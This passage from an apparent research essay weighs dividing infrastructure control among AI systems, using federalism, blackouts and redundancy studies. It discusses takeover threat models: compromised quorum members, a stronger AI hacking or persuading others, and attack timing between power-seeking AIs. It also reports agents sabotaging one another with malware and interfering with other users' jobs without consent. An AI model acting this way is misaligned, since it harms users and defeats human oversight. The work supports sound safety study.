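Neither difference in the percentages was statistically significant. Backsliding was faster and more severe on average in the federal countries, but those differences weren't significant either. The researchers also found no relationship when they measured how much authority regions had instead of simply dividing countries into federal and unitary.

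Four cases are too few to rule out a benefit. Even if federalism halved the risk of backsliding to about 10%, there would be roughly a one in ten chance that four or more of 18 federal democracies would backslide. Countries also don't adopt federalism at random. India adopted it partly to cope with ethnic divisions that threatened its unity. If countries that are hard to govern tend to choose federalism, a simple comparison of federal and non-federal democracies could hide a real benefit. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that federalism reliably protects democracy.

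### When states resisted

Kaufman and colleagues argue that states can hold back an aspiring autocrat only if they have substantial power over matters such as courts, elections, policing and public services, and enough of them are controlled by opposition parties or by ruling-party politicians who are independent of the leader. The four federal countries that underwent democratic backsliding fit this argument.

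| Country and leader | Powers of the states | States outside the leader's camp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Trump's first term | Run elections and have their own courts | 28 of 50 not fully Republican in 2020 | Remained a democracy |
| Brazil, Bolsonaro | Have their own revenue and police | 14 of 27 in 2018 | Remained a democracy |
| Venezuela, Chávez | Depend on national funds, with no control of courts or elections | 2 of 23 in 2004 | Became an autocracy |
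| India, Modi | Limited, and the national government can suspend them | 8 of 29 in 2018 | Became an autocracy by this measure, though experts disagree |

In November 2020, Republicans fully controlled 22 US states, which together had 219 of the 270 Electoral College votes needed to choose a president. Donald Trump and his allies filed 62 lawsuits over the election and lost 61, mostly in state courts. Some Republicans also refused to help. Judges with known Republican ties who sat on panels of several judges rejected Trump's claims nearly two thirds of the time, and Georgia's Republican secretary of state resisted pressure to "find" 11,780 votes.

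Brazil's President Jair Bolsonaro began with 13 allied governors, but the governors of São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro both fell out with him. In 2021, 25 of the 27 governors signed a statement promising to keep the state police within the law. However, the national court that runs Brazil's elections and the supreme court did the most to defend the 2022 result. They confirmed it quickly, sparing Brazil the long litigation seen in the United States. A central body can therefore be a good safeguard if it is hard to capture. The president appoints only two of the electoral court's seven members and must choose them from the supreme court's nominees.

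Federalism did not protect Venezuela's government from capture. Hugo Chávez's supporters in the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the national electoral council with loyalists. Before the state and local elections of 2008, the council disqualified more than 300 opposition candidates. The opposition governed some wealthy states, but differences in oil wealth, industry and location made it hard for governors to work together.

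These cases can't separate the effects of the two conditions, because both were largely met in the two countries that stayed democratic and missing in the other two. Time in office could also explain part of the difference. Trump and Bolsonaro each lost an election after one term, while Chávez governed for 14 years.

A state strong enough to resist a national autocrat can also become autocratic itself. In the United States, federalism helped some states deny Black citizens their civil and political rights for generations. Kaufman and colleagues cite research showing that such states can also undermine national democracy.

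### How long resistance lasts

Gardner (2026), in *Can Federalism Protect Subnational Liberal Democracy from Central Authoritarianism?*, doubts that states can sustain successful resistance to an authoritarian national government. States often resist, but the national government tends to punish and suppress them. Gardner thinks the most likely result, in federal and unitary countries alike, is competitive authoritarianism, in which elections continue but the ruling party has large unfair advantages. Gardner wrote after Trump's return to office and includes the United States among the countries where liberal democracy is eroding rapidly. Gardner doesn't rule out successful resistance in particular cases and calls for more research.

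An autocrat may also find federalism useful. In *Federalism as a Tool of Autocratic Consolidation* (2026), Aroney, Costa and Cunha describe how Russia kept its regional governments but made governors into agents of the central government. President Vladimir Putin abolished direct elections for governors in 2004. The elections returned in 2012, but candidates are screened for loyalty, and the Kremlin judges governors by the turnout and vote shares they deliver. In March 2022, shortly after the invasion of Ukraine, Putin made governors responsible for matters such as retail prices, mobilisation and support for soldiers' families, so the regions took on the war's unpopular burdens while he kept control of the war.

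Aroney and colleagues are also much more pessimistic about Brazil than Kaufman and colleagues. They describe its states as little more than administrative units of the national government, which has sweeping emergency powers. Kaufman and colleagues emphasise the governors' police forces and the state and local governments' tax revenue, which is high by Latin American standards. But both groups agree that governors imposed pandemic restrictions against Bolsonaro's wishes and that the supreme court upheld their right to do so. Brazil's states could therefore resist the national government in at least one emergency, even if they usually defer to it.

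Aroney and colleagues argue that federalism works only if regions have real self-rule, governments can coordinate, and society regards divided power as legitimate. The last condition is difficult to test because, without a separate measure of a country's political culture, people may infer that it has a federal culture just because federalism has worked there.

Ethiopia is their example of a federation that depended on hidden central control. Its 1995 constitution gave ethnic regions extensive rights, including a right to secede, but one ruling coalition settled disputes internally. When the coalition broke up after 2018, no side trusted the body responsible for interpreting the constitution. A war in the Tigray region from 2020 to 2022 led to roughly a million deaths. Several AI systems could likewise appear to work well together only because one company quietly resolves their disagreements.

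### Are smaller governments easier to capture?

Madison thought that a faction could dominate a smaller community more easily. Bardhan and Mookherjee (2000), in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels*, used a model of elections to examine when this is true. In the model, informed voters choose the party whose policies suit them, while campaign spending sways uninformed voters. Some rich voters form a lobby that funds parties in return for favourable policies.

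Each party then weighs the welfare of different groups when choosing its policies. The weight it gives to each rich voter is

*a* + ℓχ*G*

Here *a* is the share of rich voters who are informed, ℓ is the share who contribute to the lobby, χ is how effectively money wins votes, and *G* is the party's chance of winning. For poor and middle-income voters, the weight is just the share who are informed. If everyone is informed, χ is zero and lobbying has no effect.

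To illustrate Madison's argument with numbers, suppose that χ is 0.5 and the election is evenly balanced, so *G* is also 0.5. If 80% of the rich contribute in a small town, lobbying adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.20, to the weight of each rich voter. If only 20% contribute nationally, because the rich are too scattered to organise, lobbying adds 0.05.

Other influences can reverse the result. Local swings in opinion make the dominant party less certain of winning locally, so the lobby has less reason to fund it there. For example, if 40% of the rich contribute at both levels and the party has a 90% chance of winning nationally but a 60% chance locally, lobbying adds 0.18 nationally and 0.12 locally. A national campaign can also move its money to the most unequal districts, where it buys the most votes. In the simplest version of the model, the national government is then as captured as the most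 captured local one. If additional spending buys progressively fewer votes, national capture falls between the levels of the most and least captured local governments.

Dividing power makes no difference in one special case, where the districts are like copies of one AI model. Local and national elections produce exactly the same policies if every district has the same kinds of voters, opinion swings identically everywhere, and voters and lobbies are as well informed and organised locally as they are nationally.

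Evidence from real governments is mixed, as the model suggests. *Political Decentralization* (Mookherjee, 2014) reviews a study of 59 countries that linked decentralised spending to less corruption, but a later analysis found that the link depended on how researchers measured corruption and what else they controlled for. Studies of individual communities generally find more capture in places that are poor, remote, unequal or less literate.

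In Bangladesh, a programme offering food to families with children in school favoured the poor less in remote villages and in those with unequal landholdings. Local governments in the Indian state of West Bengal distributed services within villages in much the same way across villages, but higher levels of government gave less money to poorer and more unequal areas, so the problem lay mostly above the local level. Experiments with cash transfers in Indonesia found little or no capture by local elites.

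Capture can also be hard to detect by asking people about it. In parts of the Indian state of Maharashtra where one caste owned most of the land, wages were lower and fewer people used programmes for the poor. Where capture was greater, people tended to have stronger social ties, including more trust in community leaders. Outside information was more helpful in Uganda, where a newspaper campaign that told parents about school grants substantially reduced how much money officials diverted. In a later experiment there, involving communities in overseeing health clinics improved children's health only when the communities also received data on the clinics' performance. Local officials overseeing an AI system might similarly need independent records of what it does.

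These studies concern diverted money and poor services, which are much less serious than the seizure of a government. Germany's experience in the 1930s is closer to a takeover.

### How Germany's states lost their independence

In 1932 Prussia was the largest German state, with about three fifths of the country's population. A coalition that included the Social Democrats had governed it since 1920. Prussia had 90,000 police officers, compared with 100,000 soldiers in the national army.

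An election in April 1932 gave the Nazis and Communists 52% of the seats in Prussia's parliament. The two parties would not work together and nobody else could form a majority, so the old government stayed on as a caretaker. Germany's chancellor, Franz von Papen, was a conservative who wanted an authoritarian state. On 14 July President Paul von Hindenburg signed an undated emergency decree that allowed Papen to take over Prussia. Three days later, deadly street clashes near Hamburg gave Papen a pretext to use it, though his own government had recently lifted a ban on the Nazi paramilitary force involved. Several other states also had caretaker governments, but Papen left them alone.

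On 20 July Papen dismissed the Prussian ministers and declared a state of emergency under the army. Carl Severing, the interior minister, said he would yield only to force. That afternoon he let a newly appointed police chief and two officers lead him out of his ministry. Social Democratic leaders had decided four days earlier not to resist because they feared civil war, and high unemployment made a general strike seem hopeless. *July 1932*, in an online chronology of the Weimar Republic, attributes the lack of open revolt to divisions among workers and the army's determination to suppress one.

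Resistance might have succeeded. Otto Klepper, Prussia's finance minister, later wrote that Papen had seemed very uncertain, and that Papen's side ordered the army to move only once it was clear Severing would not fight. But Klepper was writing with hindsight, and nobody can know how many police would have obeyed an order to oppose soldiers.

Prussia went to court instead, supported by Bavaria and Baden. The court refused to suspend the decree while it considered the case. On 25 October it ruled that the president could temporarily transfer the Prussian government's powers to a commissioner, but could not remove that government permanently. The Press Association reported in *Prussian Dictatorship* (1932) that the ministers kept the right to represent Prussia in the national council. According to *October 1932*, in the same chronology, the ruling effectively validated the takeover, because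 the commissioners carried on as before. They had already begun replacing officials and police commanders who supported the republic.

Papen made the Nazis' later takeover of the states easier, though he was not acting for them. When Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis controlled only five state governments. In March, parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws by itself. A law of 31 March then dissolved every state parliament except Prussia's, which had a newly elected Nazi-led majority. The law redistributed the seats according to the national election held earlier that month, leaving the Communists' seats empty. A week later, a second law created governors who could dismiss state ministers and judges. Loyal Nazis soon ran every state, and in January 1934 the regime abolished the state parliaments.

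Germans had chosen their state parliaments in separate elections, so a party that won in one state could lose in another. Under the law of 31 March, a single national result determined the make-up of nearly all of these parliaments. The effect was much like that of installing the same update on several AI systems.

Germany's states had been vulnerable even before Papen acted. They had lost their financial independence in 1920, and Prussia was so large that taking it over removed the main rival to the national government. The constitution also let the president override any state in an emergency. A Social Democratic president had used this power in 1923 against Saxony and Thuringia, after Communists joined their governments. An emergency override for a divided power grid would carry the same risk, because whoever captured the official in charge of the override could use it.

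### When one party holds every branch

Madison wrote before modern political parties existed. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that American politicians compete mainly as members of parties rather than branches. A president's party in Congress often gains from the president's success, so it has little reason to defend Congress against him. If one party holds both branches, most of the checks between them disappear, even though the constitution hasn't changed. One party has controlled the US government more often than not since 1832, according to *Legal Paper Makes Waves* in New York University's law school magazine. Levinson and Pildes suggest giving the opposition party powers of its own.

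Some well-known investigations of American presidents and their agencies fit this argument. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* cites Watergate, the 1975 inquiry into domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and the Iran-Contra hearings, all of which took place while Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president. *Political Parties, Voting Systems, and the Separation of Powers* extends the argument beyond the United States, noting that parties can bring together institutions that a constitution separates, or divide institutions that it joins.

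Membership of the same party is the closest political parallel to shared training. A party chooses candidates with similar views, so they may respond to an event in the same way without orders. The party also helps them coordinate, which weakens both of Madison's remedies. In the example with thirteen states, suppose there is a 10% chance of a national wave of support that gives the faction a 65% chance of winning each state. Without the wave, its chance is 15% in each. Its average chance in each state is still 20%, but its chance of winning at least seven states rises from 0.7% to 8.8%.

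Gregory Elinson, another legal scholar, objects that a Congress controlled by the president's opponents has yet to defend its own powers in a sustained way. Elinson thinks disagreement within parties matters more. The Republican official in Georgia and the Brazilian governors who broke with Bolsonaro are some evidence for this view. A party label, like the name of an AI developer, is therefore only a rough guide to who will act together.

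### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

States and AI systems can lose their independence in similar ways, through a shared disposition, an emergency override, or one person's power to replace them. But a developer could change every copy of an AI model in one night, while a faction usually has to win each state separately, because each has its own voters, revenue and officials. India's ruling party took about five years to go from governing five states to 21, alone or in coalition. Even with dictatorial powers, Hitler's government took a few months to bring Germany's states under control.

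Operators can slow this down by staggering updates. If only one of five systems may change each month, and a harmful action needs three approvals, someone who corrupts the updates has to wait at least two months after the first change to control three systems. That gives auditors time to find the problem, although staggering offers no protection if the systems were already compromised.

Copies of one model also respond to pressure more uniformly than officials do. When Georgia's secretary of state refused to help Trump, officials in other states still had to make their own decisions. If copies of one model had administered the election in every state, an argument that persuaded one copy would probably have persuaded the rest. If one had firmly refused, the rest probably would have too. Copying therefore raises both the chance that every state refuses and the chance that every state gives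 in.

One clear advantage of AI systems over states is that people can test them repeatedly. Evaluators can put five models through the same simulated crisis thousands of times to see how often they give in to pressure, whereas nobody can rerun an election to see how often officials do. Evaluators can also replace a failed model without waiting for an election. Being able to replace models becomes a danger if the person seizing power chooses the replacements, as Hitler's government did when it appointed governors over Germany's states.

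Madison's reliance on ambition is the hardest part of his argument to apply to AI. He expected officials to resist because they wanted to keep their own power, but an AI system with the same motive would itself be a takeover risk. If each regional government commanded its own AI system, the ambition could come from governors instead. They would have a reason to protect their systems from the national government, and voters could remove any who failed to. The arrangement would still be weak if one party governed most of the regions, or if governors couldn't tell when their systems were taking orders from someone else.

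## Can dividing control create new ways to fail?

Regional governments could each command their own AI system and still share one electricity network. A fault in one region can change voltages and power flows in the next within a fraction of a second, regardless of who runs each region. The earlier arithmetic for partition was based on the assumption that a compromised system damages only its own region, which may not be true on a real grid.

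### When one region's failure spreads

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power, some of them for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced the start to northern Ohio. The utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines, and its staff didn't realise that their alarm system had stopped working. The trouble stayed local for about an hour. Then automatic relays, which are meant to disconnect a line when they detect a fault, began disconnecting lines that were heavily loaded but had no fault. Each disconnection shifted more power onto the remaining lines, and within seven minutes the blackout had spread across much of the north-east.

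Each relay protected its own line, as its owner had set it to do. Together, the relays were what the Task Force called the "common mode of failure" that sped up the cascade. If they had acted more slowly, the grid might have stayed stable for between 15 minutes and an hour, perhaps long enough for people to step in. Five regional AI systems could fail in the same way, even if none were misaligned, if each protected its own region by pushing the problem onto its neighbours.

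Divided oversight also delayed the response. Two organisations coordinated neighbouring parts of the grid, but they had no joint procedure for a danger that one noticed in the other's area. FirstEnergy also used an emergency power limit 22% higher than theirs for the line that set off the cascade.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 developed faster. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes a "local issue that escalated very quickly". Three groups of generators in Spain, with a combined output of 2,010 megawatts, disconnected within 20 seconds as voltages rose. That output was about 8% of Digital Substation's figure for the demand lost in Spain. Generators in Portugal were still connected at that point, but 24 seconds after the first loss, the peninsula's grid had separated from France and Morocco and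 was collapsing. Automatic defences in Spain and Portugal disconnected customers to save the rest of the system, but they couldn't stop a failure caused by high voltage.

The panel found no single cause for the blackout. One contributing factor was a joint procedure that the French and Spanish operators had followed shortly beforehand to calm oscillations in the grid. It worked, but it also raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range.

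In both blackouts, separation protected the neighbours. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance in 2025. Most of Québec kept its power in 2003 because it connects to the surrounding grid through direct-current links, which disturbances cross less easily. But separation also limits how much neighbouring grids can help each other. The Task Force notes that direct-current links can't provide instant support when a generator fails unexpectedly.

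An AI system that could black out a whole country would have a powerful threat to bargain with, even though a blackout is not itself a takeover. Suppose each of five regional systems independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, and a compromised one has a 20% chance of being able to bring down the whole grid. The chance that at least one can do so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, almost the same as the 10% chance that a single system running the grid is compromised. If any compromised regional system could bring it all down, the chance would be 41%.

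A quorum avoids this problem because no system has a region of its own to misuse, but voting can be too slow to stop a cascade. He and Yu's panel of checkers takes about four seconds per decision, so it could have made only five or six decisions in the 24 seconds before the Iberian grid separated. Protective devices have to act automatically, on settings that people choose in advance. Those settings need as much scrutiny as the AI systems, because a bad one can affect every region.

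### One supplier behind many operators

Operators with separate staff and buildings can still buy the same software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to a product that watches computers for signs of attack. The update made the software try to read a 21st piece of data when it had been given only 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million machines. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, and staff had to repair large numbers by hand.

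These organisations had little in common except the security product they used. The operators of a divided grid could face the same risk if they all ran one company's monitoring software alongside their AI systems. CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once. It later promised to release such updates in stages, much like the approach proposed earlier for AI models.

Redundancy itself caused the Amazon Web Services outage on 20 October 2025. Amazon kept three independent copies of a program that maintained the internet addresses of a large database service in Virginia, each in a separate group of data centres. According to Amazon, one copy was running unusually slowly and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. A second copy, cleaning up after its own update, then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no addresses. Many other Amazon services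 depended on the database, and full recovery took about 15 hours. Unrelated banks, government websites, messaging apps and games all had trouble that day.

Neither copy would have caused the outage alone. Each followed a sensible rule but acted without checking what the other was doing at that moment. Systems that take turns controlling a grid would need a way to reject commands that are based on outdated information about the grid.

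### How Ethereum limits dependence on one program

The developers of Ethereum, a public blockchain, try to avoid depending on one software supplier. Operators called validators each deposit money and vote on the contents of a shared ledger. An entry becomes final once validators with two thirds of the deposited money have approved it. Several teams have written separate programs for validators to run, all from the same specification. Ethereum's developers ask validators to spread themselves across these programs, though nobody can force them to.

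What a serious bug can do depends on how much of the network runs the affected program.

| Share of the network running the program | If the program stops | If the program accepts an invalid entry |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a third | Entries still become final | The other validators outvote it |
| Between one and two thirds | Nothing becomes final | Neither version of the ledger becomes final |
| More than two thirds | Nothing becomes final | The invalid entry can become final |

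The last case is the most dangerous because validators that had approved the invalid version might have to contradict their own votes to leave it, and Ethereum punishes contradictory votes by taking part of their deposits. The one-third threshold comes from the same mathematics as the Byzantine generals problem.

The case in the first row occurred on 4 December 2025, the day after a major upgrade, when a bug overloaded nearly every copy of Prysm, one of the programs. Participation in the voting fell to about 75%, and over the next four and a half hours the network missed 248 of its 1,344 scheduled blocks. Entries kept becoming final because participation stayed above two thirds. In May 2023, two programs with a larger combined share than Prysm's became overloaded, and entries on Ethereum stopped becoming final for about 25 minutes one day and for more than an hour the next.

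Having several programs did not help when their developers made the same mistake. In February 2025, three separately written programs had the same wrong setting for an upgrade on Holesky, a test network. Most validators relied on one of the three, so they backed an invalid version of the ledger, and the network needed about two weeks to recover. The pattern that Knight and Leveson found among their students also occurred on a working network.

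If a grid were controlled by five equal votes, two copies of one model would hold 40% of them. That would be enough to block every decision under Ethereum's rule, but not under a quorum of three with a trusted actuator.

### Sagan's three warnings

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined how redundancy can backfire when people are part of the system. He wrote it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many officials wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that extra guards could make a site less secure in three ways. They could introduce a common cause of failure (a "common-mode error"), for example if one of the new guards is working for the terrorists. They could encourage shirking, because each guard expects the others to keep watch. And they could lead to overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected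 take more risks.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted that guards affect one another's performance but questioned how large the effects are. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reaches zero with six guards. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a fixed share of its current value, either 15% or 5%. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if each succeeds or fails independently.

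| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's version works best with two guards, while in the last column adding more guards keeps helping. Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data showing which version was realistic, and recommended collecting it from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already staged. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but the strength of the simulated effect depends on the assumptions.

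Extra guards can also make each guard braver or more trustworthy. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stay and fight, and it might have enough people for a two-person rule, under which no guard carries out a critical task alone. A quorum applies the same rule to AI systems, so adding a system that might be compromised is not necessarily dangerous.

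Hurried expansion is a better reason for concern. Bunn thought that plants hiring quickly might do less thorough background checks. Suppose a grid operator uses five AI systems, any three of which can force a harmful action. If each has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the risk that at least three are compromised is 0.86%. If the operator adds the fifth in a hurry and its chance is 30% instead, the risk rises to 1.8%.

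Overcompensation could do more damage than that. In the earlier example with a 2% common cause, a quorum cut the risk from 10% to 2.5%. If the government responded by giving the AI systems control of four times as much infrastructure, the expected amount under compromised control would be the same as before the quorum. If the government believed the 0.86% figure and handed over even more, the expected amount would be higher than before.

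### Do AI agents check less in a team?

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones and three co-authors tested something close to shirking. They asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which in this exercise was fatal if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a manager divided it among eight coders that used the same model as the manager. The researchers repeated most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times.

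Teams of agents generally wrote less safe programs than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator can't assume that a more capable model will work more safely in a team, or that a good result on one task will carry over to another.

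The researchers had another model read the agents' records. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it harmed patients or try to fix the harm they found. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but less of the gap on the news task. Most agents fell short because they kept to their assigned part of the job, not because they were lazy, and no agent was assigned the whole job.

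Having the coders review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. That is discouraging for the design in which one AI system acts and others check it, but these reviewers approved one component at a time. Checkers on a grid could judge each action by its effect on the whole network. On most models, it helped to name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, teams with both a safety lead and a written statement of the safety requirements matched single agents on every model.

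A rough calculation shows how much less careful checkers can be in a group before the group does worse than one careful checker working alone. Suppose the lone checker misses 10% of harmful proposals. If five checkers miss proposals independently, and a quorum of three must approve a proposal for it to pass, the group does better as long as each checker misses fewer than about 25%. If each misses 30%, the group lets through 16% of harmful proposals. If any one of the five can veto a proposal, each can miss up to 63% before the group does worse than the lone checker.

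All the agents in these experiments were Claude models, and each team consisted of copies of a single model. Agents from different developers might divide responsibility differently. They would have less reason to assume the others would notice the same things, but they might also be less inclined to correct another company's model.

### Agents that serve different users

The agents in those teams shared a goal. Systems that answer to different regional governments would not, even if they all worked as intended. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents with different goals, using five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios where several users needed the same limited resource. They compared one coordinator acting for all the users with teams in which each user had a separate agent.

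| Shared resource | Measure | One coordinator | Separate agents that can communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible result | 64% | 30% |
| Software release queue | Share of the best possible result | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, information arriving in pieces | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

These figures are for Claude Opus 5. In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, coordinators honoured a user's special request about twice as often as teams did.

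The failures differed between settings. In one where agents shared a computing budget, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 when the group grew from four to sixteen. The OpenAI and Alibaba models in this setting stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had better overall results, so an operator who judged the systems only by joint performance could end up rewarding the interference.

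When agents arranged group meals and trips, messages often reached the agent placing the order too late. Somebody had sent that agent the special request in at least 94% of completed runs, but the request had entered its context before it ordered in only 47–67% of them. Paliskara and colleagues then made the ordering system block any order until the agent had read its messages. When they repeated failed runs with this change, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73%, compared with 46% when they repeated the runs unchanged. A grid actuator could likewise reject a command from a system that hadn't yet read warnings from neighbouring systems.

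Clear rules helped even more in the clinic. Opus 5 teams raised their success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%, when they were given rules such as booking urgent patients the same day and finishing the booking before ending the call. Other remedies worked only in some settings. Teams with a lead used the computing budget better, even when the lead could only give advice, but letting only a lead place the group orders made almost no difference.

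Separate agents can also fight. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents shared a codebase but were told to convert it to different programming languages. The agents often tried to shut one another down, and some spread self-replicating malware to sabotage the others. Armed forces run by rival systems could be much more dangerous than one badly coordinated force. Anderson also cites the July attack on Hugging Face, in which an agent justified continuing partly because its "peers" were doing it. Letting systems watch one another can therefore spread bad behaviour as well as warnings, even if the systems never agreed to collude.

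### Which costs can be designed away?

When AI systems share a supplier, dividing control between them is usually less useful but not harmful, because a single system would probably depend on that supplier too. Failures that spread from one system to another, weaker checking and conflict between systems are more serious because they can leave a divided grid worse off than an undivided one.

| Problem | What would reduce it | What would remain |
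|---|---|---|
| Failures spread between regions | Links that block disturbances, and protection settings agreed in advance | Less help from neighbours in an emergency |
| Operators share software | Several suppliers, and updates released in stages | Mistakes in a common specification |
| Systems check less | One system responsible for the whole, and regular tests with planted harmful proposals | Harm that the tests don't resemble |
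| Systems work at cross purposes | Written priorities, and an actuator that rejects outdated commands | Emergencies that the rules don't cover |
| People rely on the division too much | Legal limits on what AI may control | Pressure to relax the limits after years without trouble |

In the experiment by Jones and co-authors, the safety lead could change anything. On a power grid, a lead with that much power would recreate the single powerful system that dividing control was meant to avoid. A grid operator could instead let the lead inspect everything and veto actions, but not carry out any itself. A compromised lead could obstruct the grid but not take it over. The experiment didn't test a lead with such limited powers, so some of the benefit might disappear, though the advisory leads in Paliskara and colleagues' study are an encouraging sign.

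Engineering can do least about overconfidence, because the apparent success of the other safeguards causes it. Physical coupling is also hard to remove, because regions connect their grids so that they can support one another. Coupling causes fewer problems for a quorum over the whole grid than for a partition, which is a strong reason to prefer a quorum for electricity. Partition suits systems that can run for days without their neighbours, such as many water supplies.

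Whether dividing control is worth the remaining costs depends mostly on how likely a takeover is. The 2003 blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Suppose that dividing control causes one additional $7 billion blackout per decade and cuts the risk of takeover over the same period from 10% to 2.5%. Dividing control is then worthwhile if a takeover would cost more than about $93 billion, a small sum compared with lasting loss of control over a country. If it instead cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.025%, a takeover would have to cost more than about $9 trillion.

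## Would the division last if one AI system became much stronger?

The figures for a quorum are based on the assumption that its members are equally powerful. If a compromised system were much more capable than the rest, it might gain control of several votes by hacking other members or persuading them with arguments whose flaws they can't see. It might also build up so much computing power and money elsewhere that the others' votes no longer matter.

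In the earlier example of five systems and a quorum of three, suppose only the strongest system can win over others. If it can win over one of the sound systems, the risk rises from 0.86% to 3.8%. If it can win over two, the risk is 10.3%, slightly higher than the 10% risk of having the strongest system run the grid alone.

The strongest system might not be one of the five. A company could have a better model that it uses only internally, and that model could attack the grid from outside.

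### How long weaker systems have to defend themselves

In the draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether advanced AI will lead to one dominant system or several. Their simplest model has two power-seeking systems, and the first to arrive attacks as soon as it can. An attack is anything that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place.

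Four lengths of time matter. Takeoff time runs from a system's creation until it is acting freely and able to attack or defend. The lag is how much later the second system's takeoff begins. Attack time and defence time are how long a system then needs to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The first system can strike after its takeoff time plus the attack time. The second is safe after the lag, its own takeoff time and the defence time. The model assumes that both takeoffs last equally long, so they cancel out, and the attack succeeds if

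attack time < lag + defence time

The paper gives two numerical cases. The table treats the numbers as days, counted from the end of the first system's takeoff.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Attack comes on | Defence is ready on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | Day 6 | Day 63 | The first system wins |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | Day 30 | Day 18 | The balance holds |

In the second case the defender has 12 days to spare. If each figure is uncertain by one to three days, the attacker's chance of winning is still only about 0.3%. But the short lag isn't enough by itself, because an attack that took 10 days instead of 30 would succeed.

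Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacks may well be quicker to prepare than defences, at least at first. Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find one at random. There is a 99% chance that the attacker has found a flaw the defender hasn't fixed. A defender who finds all 100 is safe, so heavy investment can shift the advantage to defence.

More rivals also make an attack less attractive. A leader that wants sole control has to defeat all of them and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had an independent 50% chance against each of four rivals, it would beat all four only 6% of the time. A leader unsure whether it was ahead would have more reason to defend itself, in case an unseen rival struck first.

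Requiring only a quorum removes much of this benefit. To control a grid that requires three approvals out of five, the leader needs to defeat only two of the other four, which it has a 69% chance of doing. The model is also optimistic. It assumes that a finished defence always works and that there is only one round, but a leader that kept getting stronger could try again.

### Are people safer with several powers?

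Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people are less likely to lose all influence if several systems share power. In their example, each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will share human values. People might also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

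The argument depends on the systems' values being independent. If all the systems had the same training, they might all share human values or all lack them, leaving only a 10% chance that any of them shares human values. The argument also requires many systems, because with only five there is a 59% chance that none shares human values.

Even a friendly tenth might not be able to protect anyone if attacking is much easier than defending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long wars between AI systems could kill bystanders, and that if such wars were likely enough, gambling on a single system could be safer. They still tentatively prefer several systems.

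### Why a leader might not pull far ahead

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) contrasts a future in which one AI controls everything with one in which many AIs of roughly similar power compete and cooperate. Millidge leans towards the second but calls the whole discussion highly speculative.

His main reason is how fast AI could improve itself. To pull far ahead, a system has to double its capability in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Suppose the nearest rival is always 12 weeks behind on the same path. If capability doubles every 24 weeks, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every four weeks, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 4,000 times as capable.

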